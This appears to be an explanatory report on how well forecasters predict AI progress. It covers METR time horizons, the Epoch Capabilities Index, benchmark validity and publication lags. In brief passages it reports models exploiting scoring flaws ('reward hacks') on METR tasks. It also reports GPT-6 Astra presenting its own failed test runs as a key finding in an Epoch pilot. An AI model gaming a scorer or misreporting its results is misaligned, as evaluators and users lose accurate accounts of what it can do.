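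An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers improved in the second year, but the superforecasters continued to underestimate progress.

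The forecasters who were too cautious about AI overestimated progress in climate technology, so their caution was not a general reluctance to expect technological progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

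Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming that nothing changes and extending the current trend. As with the timelines in the AI Digest survey, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks.

More recent panels have done little better on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys researchers, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a wave that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. One question was about the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey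 closed, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33 percent, five years ahead of that forecast.

The benchmark was coarse, though. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. That was a large improvement, but going from one problem to five makes it look larger than going from three to five.

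The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon began to look too low even sooner. In a survey wave that opened on April 20, 2026, participants estimated the longest task that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, a stricter standard than the usual 50 percent. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

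### Cotra's numbers for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was too low by nearly half. She then published median forecasts for the end of 2026, most with a range from her 20th to her 80th percentile, which she thought had a 60 percent chance of containing the answer.

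| Quantity | Starting figure | Median for end of 2026 | 20th–80th percentile | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon (50%) | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | None given | 174 |
| Annualized December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion | About $118 billion without xAI |
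| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% | Awaits December poll |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | +4 points | −10 to +8 points | Awaits comparable poll |

The time horizon comes from Kinniment and colleagues, whose November update used new, harder tasks. METR has changed how it measures time horizons twice since Cotra made her forecast. Two weeks after her forecast, METR (2026) expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or longer, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31. By May, METR was warning in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks, so her forecast allowed for some of this.

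In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her original forecast of 24 hours was much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. The latest figure is much closer to 24 hours. The tasks are different and the year is not over, but her revision looks like the reaction to o3 in the AI Digest survey, when one striking result led people to raise their forecasts too far.

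Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a capabilities index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above Cotra's median. Scores on the index can shift by a few points. The newsletter listed the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 169, but Lee had reported 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A three-point difference would still leave the record above Cotra's median.

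The $118 billion revenue figure combines annualized estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune reported, from Anthropic's securities filing, that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion a year. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) provides the OpenAI figure used in the total. The total therefore mixes a quarterly average with a monthly rate. It also depends on how revenue is defined: Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that OpenAI's annualized figure had fallen from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of accounting. Still, Cotra's median looks somewhat low, and the total looks safely within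 her range.

So far, all three quantities with current figures have passed her medians, and the two for which she gave ranges are within those ranges. Revenue was an outlier in 2025 but is not one now. Her best guess was that it had grown about fivefold the year before, and she forecast that it would grow almost fourfold.

### The choice of questions

A forecaster's record also depends on which questions they answered. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 97 percent, their expected Brier score is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03. When they say 60 percent, it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which is about eight times worse. They can therefore improve their average by skipping uncertain questions, without becoming more skilled.

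Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017) point out in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* that the Brier score and similar rules ignore which questions people choose to answer. They built a statistical model that estimates people's ability from these choices as well as from the probabilities they give. Good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so people's choices were evidence of skill.

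In the AI Digest survey, 380 people answered the RE-Bench question and 317 the revenue question, so the medians come from somewhat different groups. Comparisons also depend on when people forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, came 41st of 413 overall but eighth of the 138 who forecast before o3. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, an earlier paper by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, develops methods for cases where people forecast at different times or answer questions of different difficulty.

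Survey writers make a similar choice for all respondents by selecting the questions, though Merkle and colleagues did not study this. If AI Digest had asked about LiveCodeBench Pro instead of RE-Bench, it might have been harder to conclude that forecasters predict benchmark scores well.

### Easier to foresee, or better documented?

In the 2025 survey, forecasters did worse on AI's real-world effects than on benchmarks, perhaps because benchmarks are inherently easier to predict. The best score to date on a benchmark cannot fall, and developers work hard to raise scores on popular ones. Epoch AI instead thinks forecasters probably did worse partly because they had less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate from. If so, better records of revenue or misuse could make those questions as easy to forecast as benchmarks.

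The survey's two largest underestimates support Epoch AI's reading. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, but that explains only part of the revenue miss. Epoch AI calculates that even the right starting figure and the fastest growth that many respondents expected would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

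Public concern is harder to explain this way. Gallup's published monthly figures, which respondents could see, had stayed around or below 0.5 percent for most of 2024. Respondents expected a break from that trend, but it did not come. Their median forecast missed by almost 1.4 percentage points, while repeating the last average would have missed by less than 0.3.

The other groups' results suggest that benchmark scores are not inherently easy to forecast. MATH and MMLU were well-known tests with published scores, yet skilled forecasters gave low odds to the actual results. Those forecasts looked up to three years ahead, while the AI Digest survey looked only one year ahead, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. The longer horizon cannot explain the miss on LiveCodeBench Pro, because that forecast was for the following year and proved wrong almost immediately.

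Differences between the respondents may explain more. AI Digest's volunteers expected unusually fast progress, and progress on benchmarks was fast in 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected slow progress and did badly. Since no group answered both sets of questions, we cannot separate the effect of the question from the effect of who answered it. A fairer test would have the same people forecast benchmarks and real-world effects over the same period, with equally long and up-to-date data for both. It would also compare their forecasts with a simple extension of each trend.

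## What does a benchmark score say about useful or dangerous ability?

Someone who forecasts a benchmark score perfectly still has to work out what the score means. Psychologists face the same difficulty because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from test answers. They use the term *construct validity* for how well a test measures what people take it to measure.

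A score can be valid for one conclusion and not for another. Good results on short programming problems may show that an AI system can fix small bugs, but not that it could maintain a large program for a year. A score is less valid when the test leaves out an important part of the ability, or when something else affects the score, such as the system having seen the answers before. Researchers can look for both problems by comparing scores with how systems perform outside the test.

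### How scores and ability come apart

Benchmark tasks are usually cleaner than real work, as with RE-Bench's seven machine-learning problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model. An average score on RE-Bench's problems would not reveal such large differences between parts of the same job.

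Automatic grading can also miss part of the ability. SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if the program passes its tests, but the people who maintain a program also care whether they can read and extend the code. The summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

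Developers can also train their models for a particular test. LMArena is a site where people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which models wrote them. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on the site. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when the site added it. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the second-place ranking and learned very little about the model people could use.

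This can happen without anyone aiming at a particular benchmark. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Most benchmarks also need answers that a program can check, so training tends to bring larger gains in the abilities that benchmarks cover than in those they leave out.

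A model can find the right answer without the reasoning that the question was meant to test. FrontierMath's answers were meant to be hard to guess. In 2025 Epoch AI asked mathematicians to read how OpenAI's o3-mini had reached its answers. They found that it drew on a great deal of mathematical knowledge but often used informal shortcuts, such as assuming that a pattern continued, where a mathematician would have looked for a proof. These shortcuts matter much more to someone who wants to know whether a model can prove theorems than to someone who only needs a correct number. METR has a related problem with models that exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn points without doing the task. It searches for these "reward hacks", and several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a result.

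Faulty questions can limit how high a model can score. OpenAI helped select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and later audited 138 that its models often failed. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4 percent of these had tests that rejected working solutions, for example because they required details the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed only these would score 84 percent, slightly above the best score at the end of 2025, 80.9 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models reproduced the original fixes for some problems from their training data, which could help them pass even a faulty test. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

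A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Forecast questions about the last few points are then a poor guide to ability. On SWE-bench Verified, those points may depend more on memorization and faulty tests than on programming skill.

A benchmark's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. OSWorld's makers revised it substantially in July 2025, and some of its tasks depend on live websites, which change over time. OSWorld is supposed to test whether a model can use a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, but Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15 percent of the tasks by typing commands, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30 percent.

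OSWorld now also has a version 2.0, on which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6 percent, up from 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. By coincidence, 72.6 percent is also the figure Epoch AI settled on for the best score on the older OSWorld at the end of 2025. Plotting both figures on the same chart would wrongly suggest that AI had made no progress at using computers. A question writer can avoid this by naming the benchmark's version and saying what happens if its makers change it.

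### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A horizon of two hours is easier to picture than a score of 60 percent, and the measured horizon can keep rising as long as someone can build longer tasks.

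METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task, usually six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is

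P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of eight hours and succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks. Its success curve is symmetrical when task length is on a logarithmic scale. One hour is eight hours halved three times, so the agent should succeed 20 percent of the time on tasks that take people 64 hours, which is eight hours doubled three times. A reader could not infer this from the 50 percent horizon alone, because another agent with the same horizon could have a much steeper curve.

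A time horizon based on a 50 percent success rate can overstate how useful a system is and understate how dangerous it is, because the system may always succeed on some tasks and always fail on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needed dependable work could trust it with only about a third of these tasks, while an attacker who could keep trying until something worked might eventually succeed at two-thirds.

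In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply them by ten in a year. Their estimate of up to 27 hours covers only the tasks with checkable answers, though the new suite also includes more open-ended work. Public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization.

The models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, though METR's own post calls them "borderline-useful". The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on work that is hard to score.

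METR takes this difference into account when it judges a model overall. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, which was to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development.

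### The time horizon as a target

A forecast of the time horizon is hardest to interpret when models succeed at almost all of the tasks used to measure it. The tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). They therefore provide little evidence about the task length at which such a model's success rate would fall to one half. Results on a few tasks can then move the estimate by many hours, which is why the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide.

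The human times are uncertain too, but METR's standard calculation treats them as exact and leaves out failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the calculation without these simplifications. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but it could still be wrong if METR tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

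Changing the tasks can change both the horizons and the trend. When METR expanded its suite in January 2026, it estimated several horizons again.

| Model | Original suite | Expanded suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

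A forecast question might be whether METR will estimate Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at five hours or more. It would resolve "no" under the original estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes and "yes" under the later estimate of 5 hours and 20 minutes, though the model had not changed.

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so progress also looked faster. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the expanded one. If those trends continued for a year, horizons would grow by a factor of 4.6 at the first rate and 6.9 at the second. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* acknowledges that the new tasks slightly change what it is estimating, but argues that the better suite justifies this. Changing the suite is reasonable for measuring current models, but it causes problems for anyone who has already made a forecast.

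Equal percentage increases in the time horizon also do not mean equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only a little harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR estimated a horizon of under four minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so leading models crossed this easier range between those two releases. Forecasters who extend the trend from that period may be assuming that later doublings are equally easy.

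The times also describe people who are new to the work. METR's tasks come with all the necessary information, while an employee often relies on past conversations and knowledge of the company's code. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean a system can do a day's work for an experienced employee. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

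The same model can have a very different time horizon on other tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with METR's 12, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's revised estimate of about 3.6. The doubling times are much closer, at 4.8 months for WeirdML and 4.3 months (131 days) for METR.

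### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids relying on any one benchmark. Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that together they match the published scores as closely as possible. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

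A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Two models far above that difficulty should both score close to 100 percent, so the benchmark can't be used to tell which is better. Most of the information for comparing them then comes from harder benchmarks. Models don't need to have taken all the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The index can therefore be used to track progress for years, even as individual benchmarks saturate.

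The units of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a score of 174 does not mean that a model is 16 percent more capable than GPT-5. The index is better at showing which of two models is more capable than at showing by how much.

One number also hides differences between abilities. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Someone who used the overall index to judge which model was closer to automating programming would have picked the wrong one.

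Combining benchmarks reduces errors that affect only one of them, such as a few faulty questions, but does not remove a bias they share. If most benchmarks consist of clean tasks that a program can grade, the index will mainly measure how well models do such tasks, however many benchmarks Epoch AI adds.

### Tests on real work

Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. People grade the results by the standards they use for employees, and a score of 100 percent means Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 percent in the October 2026 round. Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task.

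Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65 percent does not mean AI is 65 percent of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra did much of the work but drew the wrong conclusion. It gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

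The newer models in the November round also fell short of the employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent in that round, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so Epoch could not have saved time by letting models do the grading.

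Comparing the rounds suggests that a model that gains on the index may or may not get better at Epoch's work. Between rounds, OpenAI's best model gained several points on the index but stayed at 65 percent on Epoch's work. Anthropic's also gained on the index, and rose from 65 to about 82 percent on Epoch's work. The comparison is rough, partly because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could make acceptable charts in one try most of the time. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also means that the average can stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

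A 17-point gap on one employer's tasks may not hold elsewhere. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 14 data providers, in fields including chip design, biology, law and finance. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it found the model weak at software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's work but worse on GDPx, so "better at real work" is too vague for a forecast question unless the writer specifies whose work it is and who will judge it.

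The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, shows how low success rates can be when clients' standards decide the result. The best agent automated only 2.5 percent of the projects. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional standards, and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are useful mainly as a baseline for measuring progress.

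In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can complete at work. He converts index scores into METR-style time horizons and compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for matching models. The largest gap he reports is for the leading models on September 1. Their converted horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

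The size of this gap depends heavily on Naam's method. He extrapolated the long horizons from the index; METR did not measure them. The 80 percent standard is also very sensitive to tasks that models fail for reasons unrelated to length. If a quarter of employees' requests were impossible or too vague, no model could reach 80 percent on requests of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. METR checks its tasks for such problems, but employees don't check their requests in the same way.

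OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks suggests a smaller gap. If agents complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and success falls steadily with length, their 50 percent horizon is probably around two or three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours that METR found on its checkable tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it supports Naam's view that benchmark horizons are much longer than those in everyday research.

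### What benchmarks are still good for

Despite these problems, benchmark scores often provide information about ability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even those that test quite different skills. One explanation is that benchmarks partly measure a general ability that would also help with real work, and another is that developers train their models on similar kinds of checkable tasks. Both are probably true, and comparing benchmarks with one another cannot show how much each contributes. Tests like Epoch's can help, because people judge work that developers are less likely to have trained their models to do.

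Benchmarks are also cheap to repeat because a program can usually grade the answers, while Epoch has to pay people to judge every piece of work. METR's estimates fall in between and take at least one to two weeks per model. Repeated measurements show changes in the pace of progress that a single careful study would miss. Epoch fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

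A major reason forecasters value the time horizon is its long record. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." The evidence supports extrapolating its trend more than it supports taking a particular number of hours literally. Its doubling time hardly changed in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, and WeirdML's doubling time was similar even though its horizons were much longer. But the doubling time fell by a fifth when METR changed its tasks, so the trend also depends on which tasks are used.

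For dangerous abilities, a low score can be more informative than a high one. A model that fails at clean, well-explained hacking tasks will probably struggle with a real company's messy network, while one that succeeds may or may not manage it. But a low score is reassuring only if the evaluators gave the model good tools and enough attempts. METR ran GPT-4o on the same tasks with two setups and estimated horizons of 9.2 and 6 minutes. As models pass more of the clean tasks, evaluators get fewer low scores and need harder tests or evidence from real use to judge how much danger remains.

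## What happens when results are published late, in part or not at all?

Even a good test can settle a forecast question only after someone runs it and publishes the result. The *reporting lag* is the time between something becoming true and its publication in a form that can settle a question. Someone who forgets this lag may read a "no" as evidence that AI has not reached some level of ability, when a company has reached it but not published the result.

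### From a finished model to a settled answer

A developer decides when outsiders learn about a model and who may use it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, but gave only trusted cyber defenders access to the model (Anthropic, 2026). A question about the best announced model could have had a different answer that day from a question about the best model the public could use. Developers also keep results secret to protect their lead. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to keep other developers from benefiting.

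An outside tester then needs access, money and time. METR runs about 1,000 attempts for each time-horizon estimate. These should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs. For open models, METR also has to find a hosting company that stores no data, because its tasks are private. It skips some releases. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models it had not measured. It publishes an estimate only once the model is public, and warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

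These delays can push a result past a question's deadline. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, but METR added their time horizons on February 3 and 4, 2026. A question about the longest horizon published by the end of 2025 would have excluded both models. The delay also affected new forecasts. When Cotra made hers in mid-January, she started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had the longest horizon METR had reported, though the other two models were already in use.

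A tester may also measure a different version from the one customers get. Epoch AI explains that some published results for Mythos Preview came from an early internal version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic released in April was much stronger. METR's result for the model, published in May, is also labelled "early".

Figures can change after publication too. In March 2026, METR corrected a calculation mistake that had affected its earlier time horizons. Anthropic revised the Mythos Preview system card a day after publishing it, partly to distinguish its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI's public one. A question that refers only to "the ECI score" could resolve differently depending on which version the resolver uses.

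Finally, whoever resolves the question has to decide whether the result counts. OpenAI reported 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified for o3 in December 2024, but AI Digest rejected the score because the model had five attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed. A working programmer cannot see the hidden tests and so cannot tell which of the five attempts passes them. Under AI Digest's rules, the record that month was 62 percent. Some respondents had started from about 72 percent, which may be one reason the median forecast of 88 percent was too high.

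### How the 2025 survey settled incomplete results

The RE-Bench answer used only five of the benchmark's seven problems. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13 on those five. If it had made no improvement on the other two, and so scored 0 on them, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If the other two were the problems with the highest maximum scores, 2.53 and 2.51, and it had reached both, its average would have been 1.53.

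The median forecast of 1.1 therefore looks accurate only if we assume that Gemini 3 Pro would have done about as well on the missing problems. That assumption is reasonable, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

Incomplete results were less of a problem for Cybench. Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of its 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them, or 82 percent. Including the missing task would have put the result between 80 and 82.5 percent, still far above the median forecast of 62 percent.

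Leaving out a few more tasks can change a model's score a lot. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity results in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic later ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure constraints. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89 percent on those, seven points higher than before, although the model had not changed. That is about 31 tasks solved, so the higher score is what one would expect if Opus 4.5 had solved only one of the four additional tasks that Anthropic dropped. The test settings may also have differed.

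For FrontierMath, the starting and final figures came from different testers. AI Digest told respondents that o3 had scored 24 percent, which was AI Digest's best guess based on OpenAI's reported result and estimates of what the attempts had cost. The final figure of 40.7 percent came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was about 18.7 percent. The survey's two figures give a gain of 16.7 points after o3, but Epoch AI's figures give a gain of 22 points, about a third larger.

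### When forecasters expect a cover-up

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Many who explained their Cybench forecasts expected laboratories to withhold high scores, since these would suggest that a model could help with cyberattacks and would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one of two main reasons the median forecast was 20 points too low. The other is that respondents expected the benchmark to be hard and did not extend its existing trend.

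Their suspicion had some basis. By May 2025, nobody had published a Cybench score for o3, but OpenAI reported that o3 solved 58 percent of the professional-level tasks in its own hacking tests, up from 23 percent for o1. AI Digest expected o3 to beat o1 by a wide margin on Cybench too.

But the question asked for the best score by any system, so only one developer had to publish a high score. Suppose three developers have similar models and each has a 50 percent chance of publishing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. Forecasters who thought about what a typical laboratory would do could easily underestimate this chance. The calculation is less useful if one developer is far ahead, because if that developer does not publish, the best published score may be much lower than the best score achieved.

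### Tests that go out of use

A developer may also stop reporting a score because it no longer finds the test useful. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends using SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI had introduced SWE-bench Verified 18 months earlier and had used it to track risks from its own models. A question about the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2026 can still resolve, but the answer now depends on the developers that continue to publish their scores.

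Cybench lost its value even faster. AI World reports that Anthropic called it saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months after Opus 4.5. By April 2026, both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran. If a later system card contains no Cybench score, the most likely explanation is that the tasks are too easy for the model, not that the model is weak.

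Independent testers also replace benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and the original Humanity's Last Exam as "legacy" evaluations, though all five were common in model announcements not long ago. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks lasted longer when experts selected their contents, but not when the test data was kept private. A question that resolves in three years should therefore not depend on one of today's popular tests unless the question's author has arranged for someone to keep running the test.

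### What a delay does to a forecast

Suppose an event has an 80 percent chance of happening this year and is equally likely to happen at any time in the year. If it happens, there is a 20 percent chance that nobody ever publishes it. Otherwise, the delay before publication is exponentially distributed with a mean of three months, so most delays are short and a few are very long.

The chance that someone publishes an event by the deadline depends on when it happens. If t months remain in the year, that chance is 0.8 × (1 − e^(−t/3)). It is about 79 percent for an event on January 1, 51 percent for one at the end of September and zero for one on the last day of December. Averaged over the year, the share is

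0.8 × [1 − (3/12) × (1 − e^(−4))] ≈ 0.60

The correct forecast that the event will happen *and* someone will publish it in time is therefore 0.80 × 0.60, or about 48 percent.

Out of 100 such years, the event would happen and be published in time in about 48. In another 16 it would happen but be published too late, and in 16 more it would happen but never be published. In the remaining 20 it would not happen. A question that requires publication would resolve "no" in 52 of the 100 years, but the event would have happened in 32 of those. If nothing were published in a year, there would still be a 61 percent chance that the event had happened.

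A forecaster who understood the world perfectly but ignored publication would say 80 percent and expect a Brier score of about 0.35. One who knew nothing and said 50 percent would score 0.25 and look like the better forecaster, because lower scores are better.

When a quantity grows quickly, even a short delay makes published figures much too low. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month-old figure is 2^(−3/3.6), or about 56 percent, of the current value. If the trend had continued, a three-month-old horizon of 27 hours would mean that the best current model was at about 48 hours. Two weeks of testing alone would make a figure about 8 percent too low.

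Late publication can still decide how a question resolves when the measure changes more slowly. At the start of 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15.5 points a year, or almost four points every three months. In Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, most of the answer ranges are five points wide, and only scores that Epoch AI has reported by December 31 count. Forecasters therefore need to estimate which models Epoch AI will have scored by then, and these may not include the best models in existence.

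### Why "no report" differs from "no"

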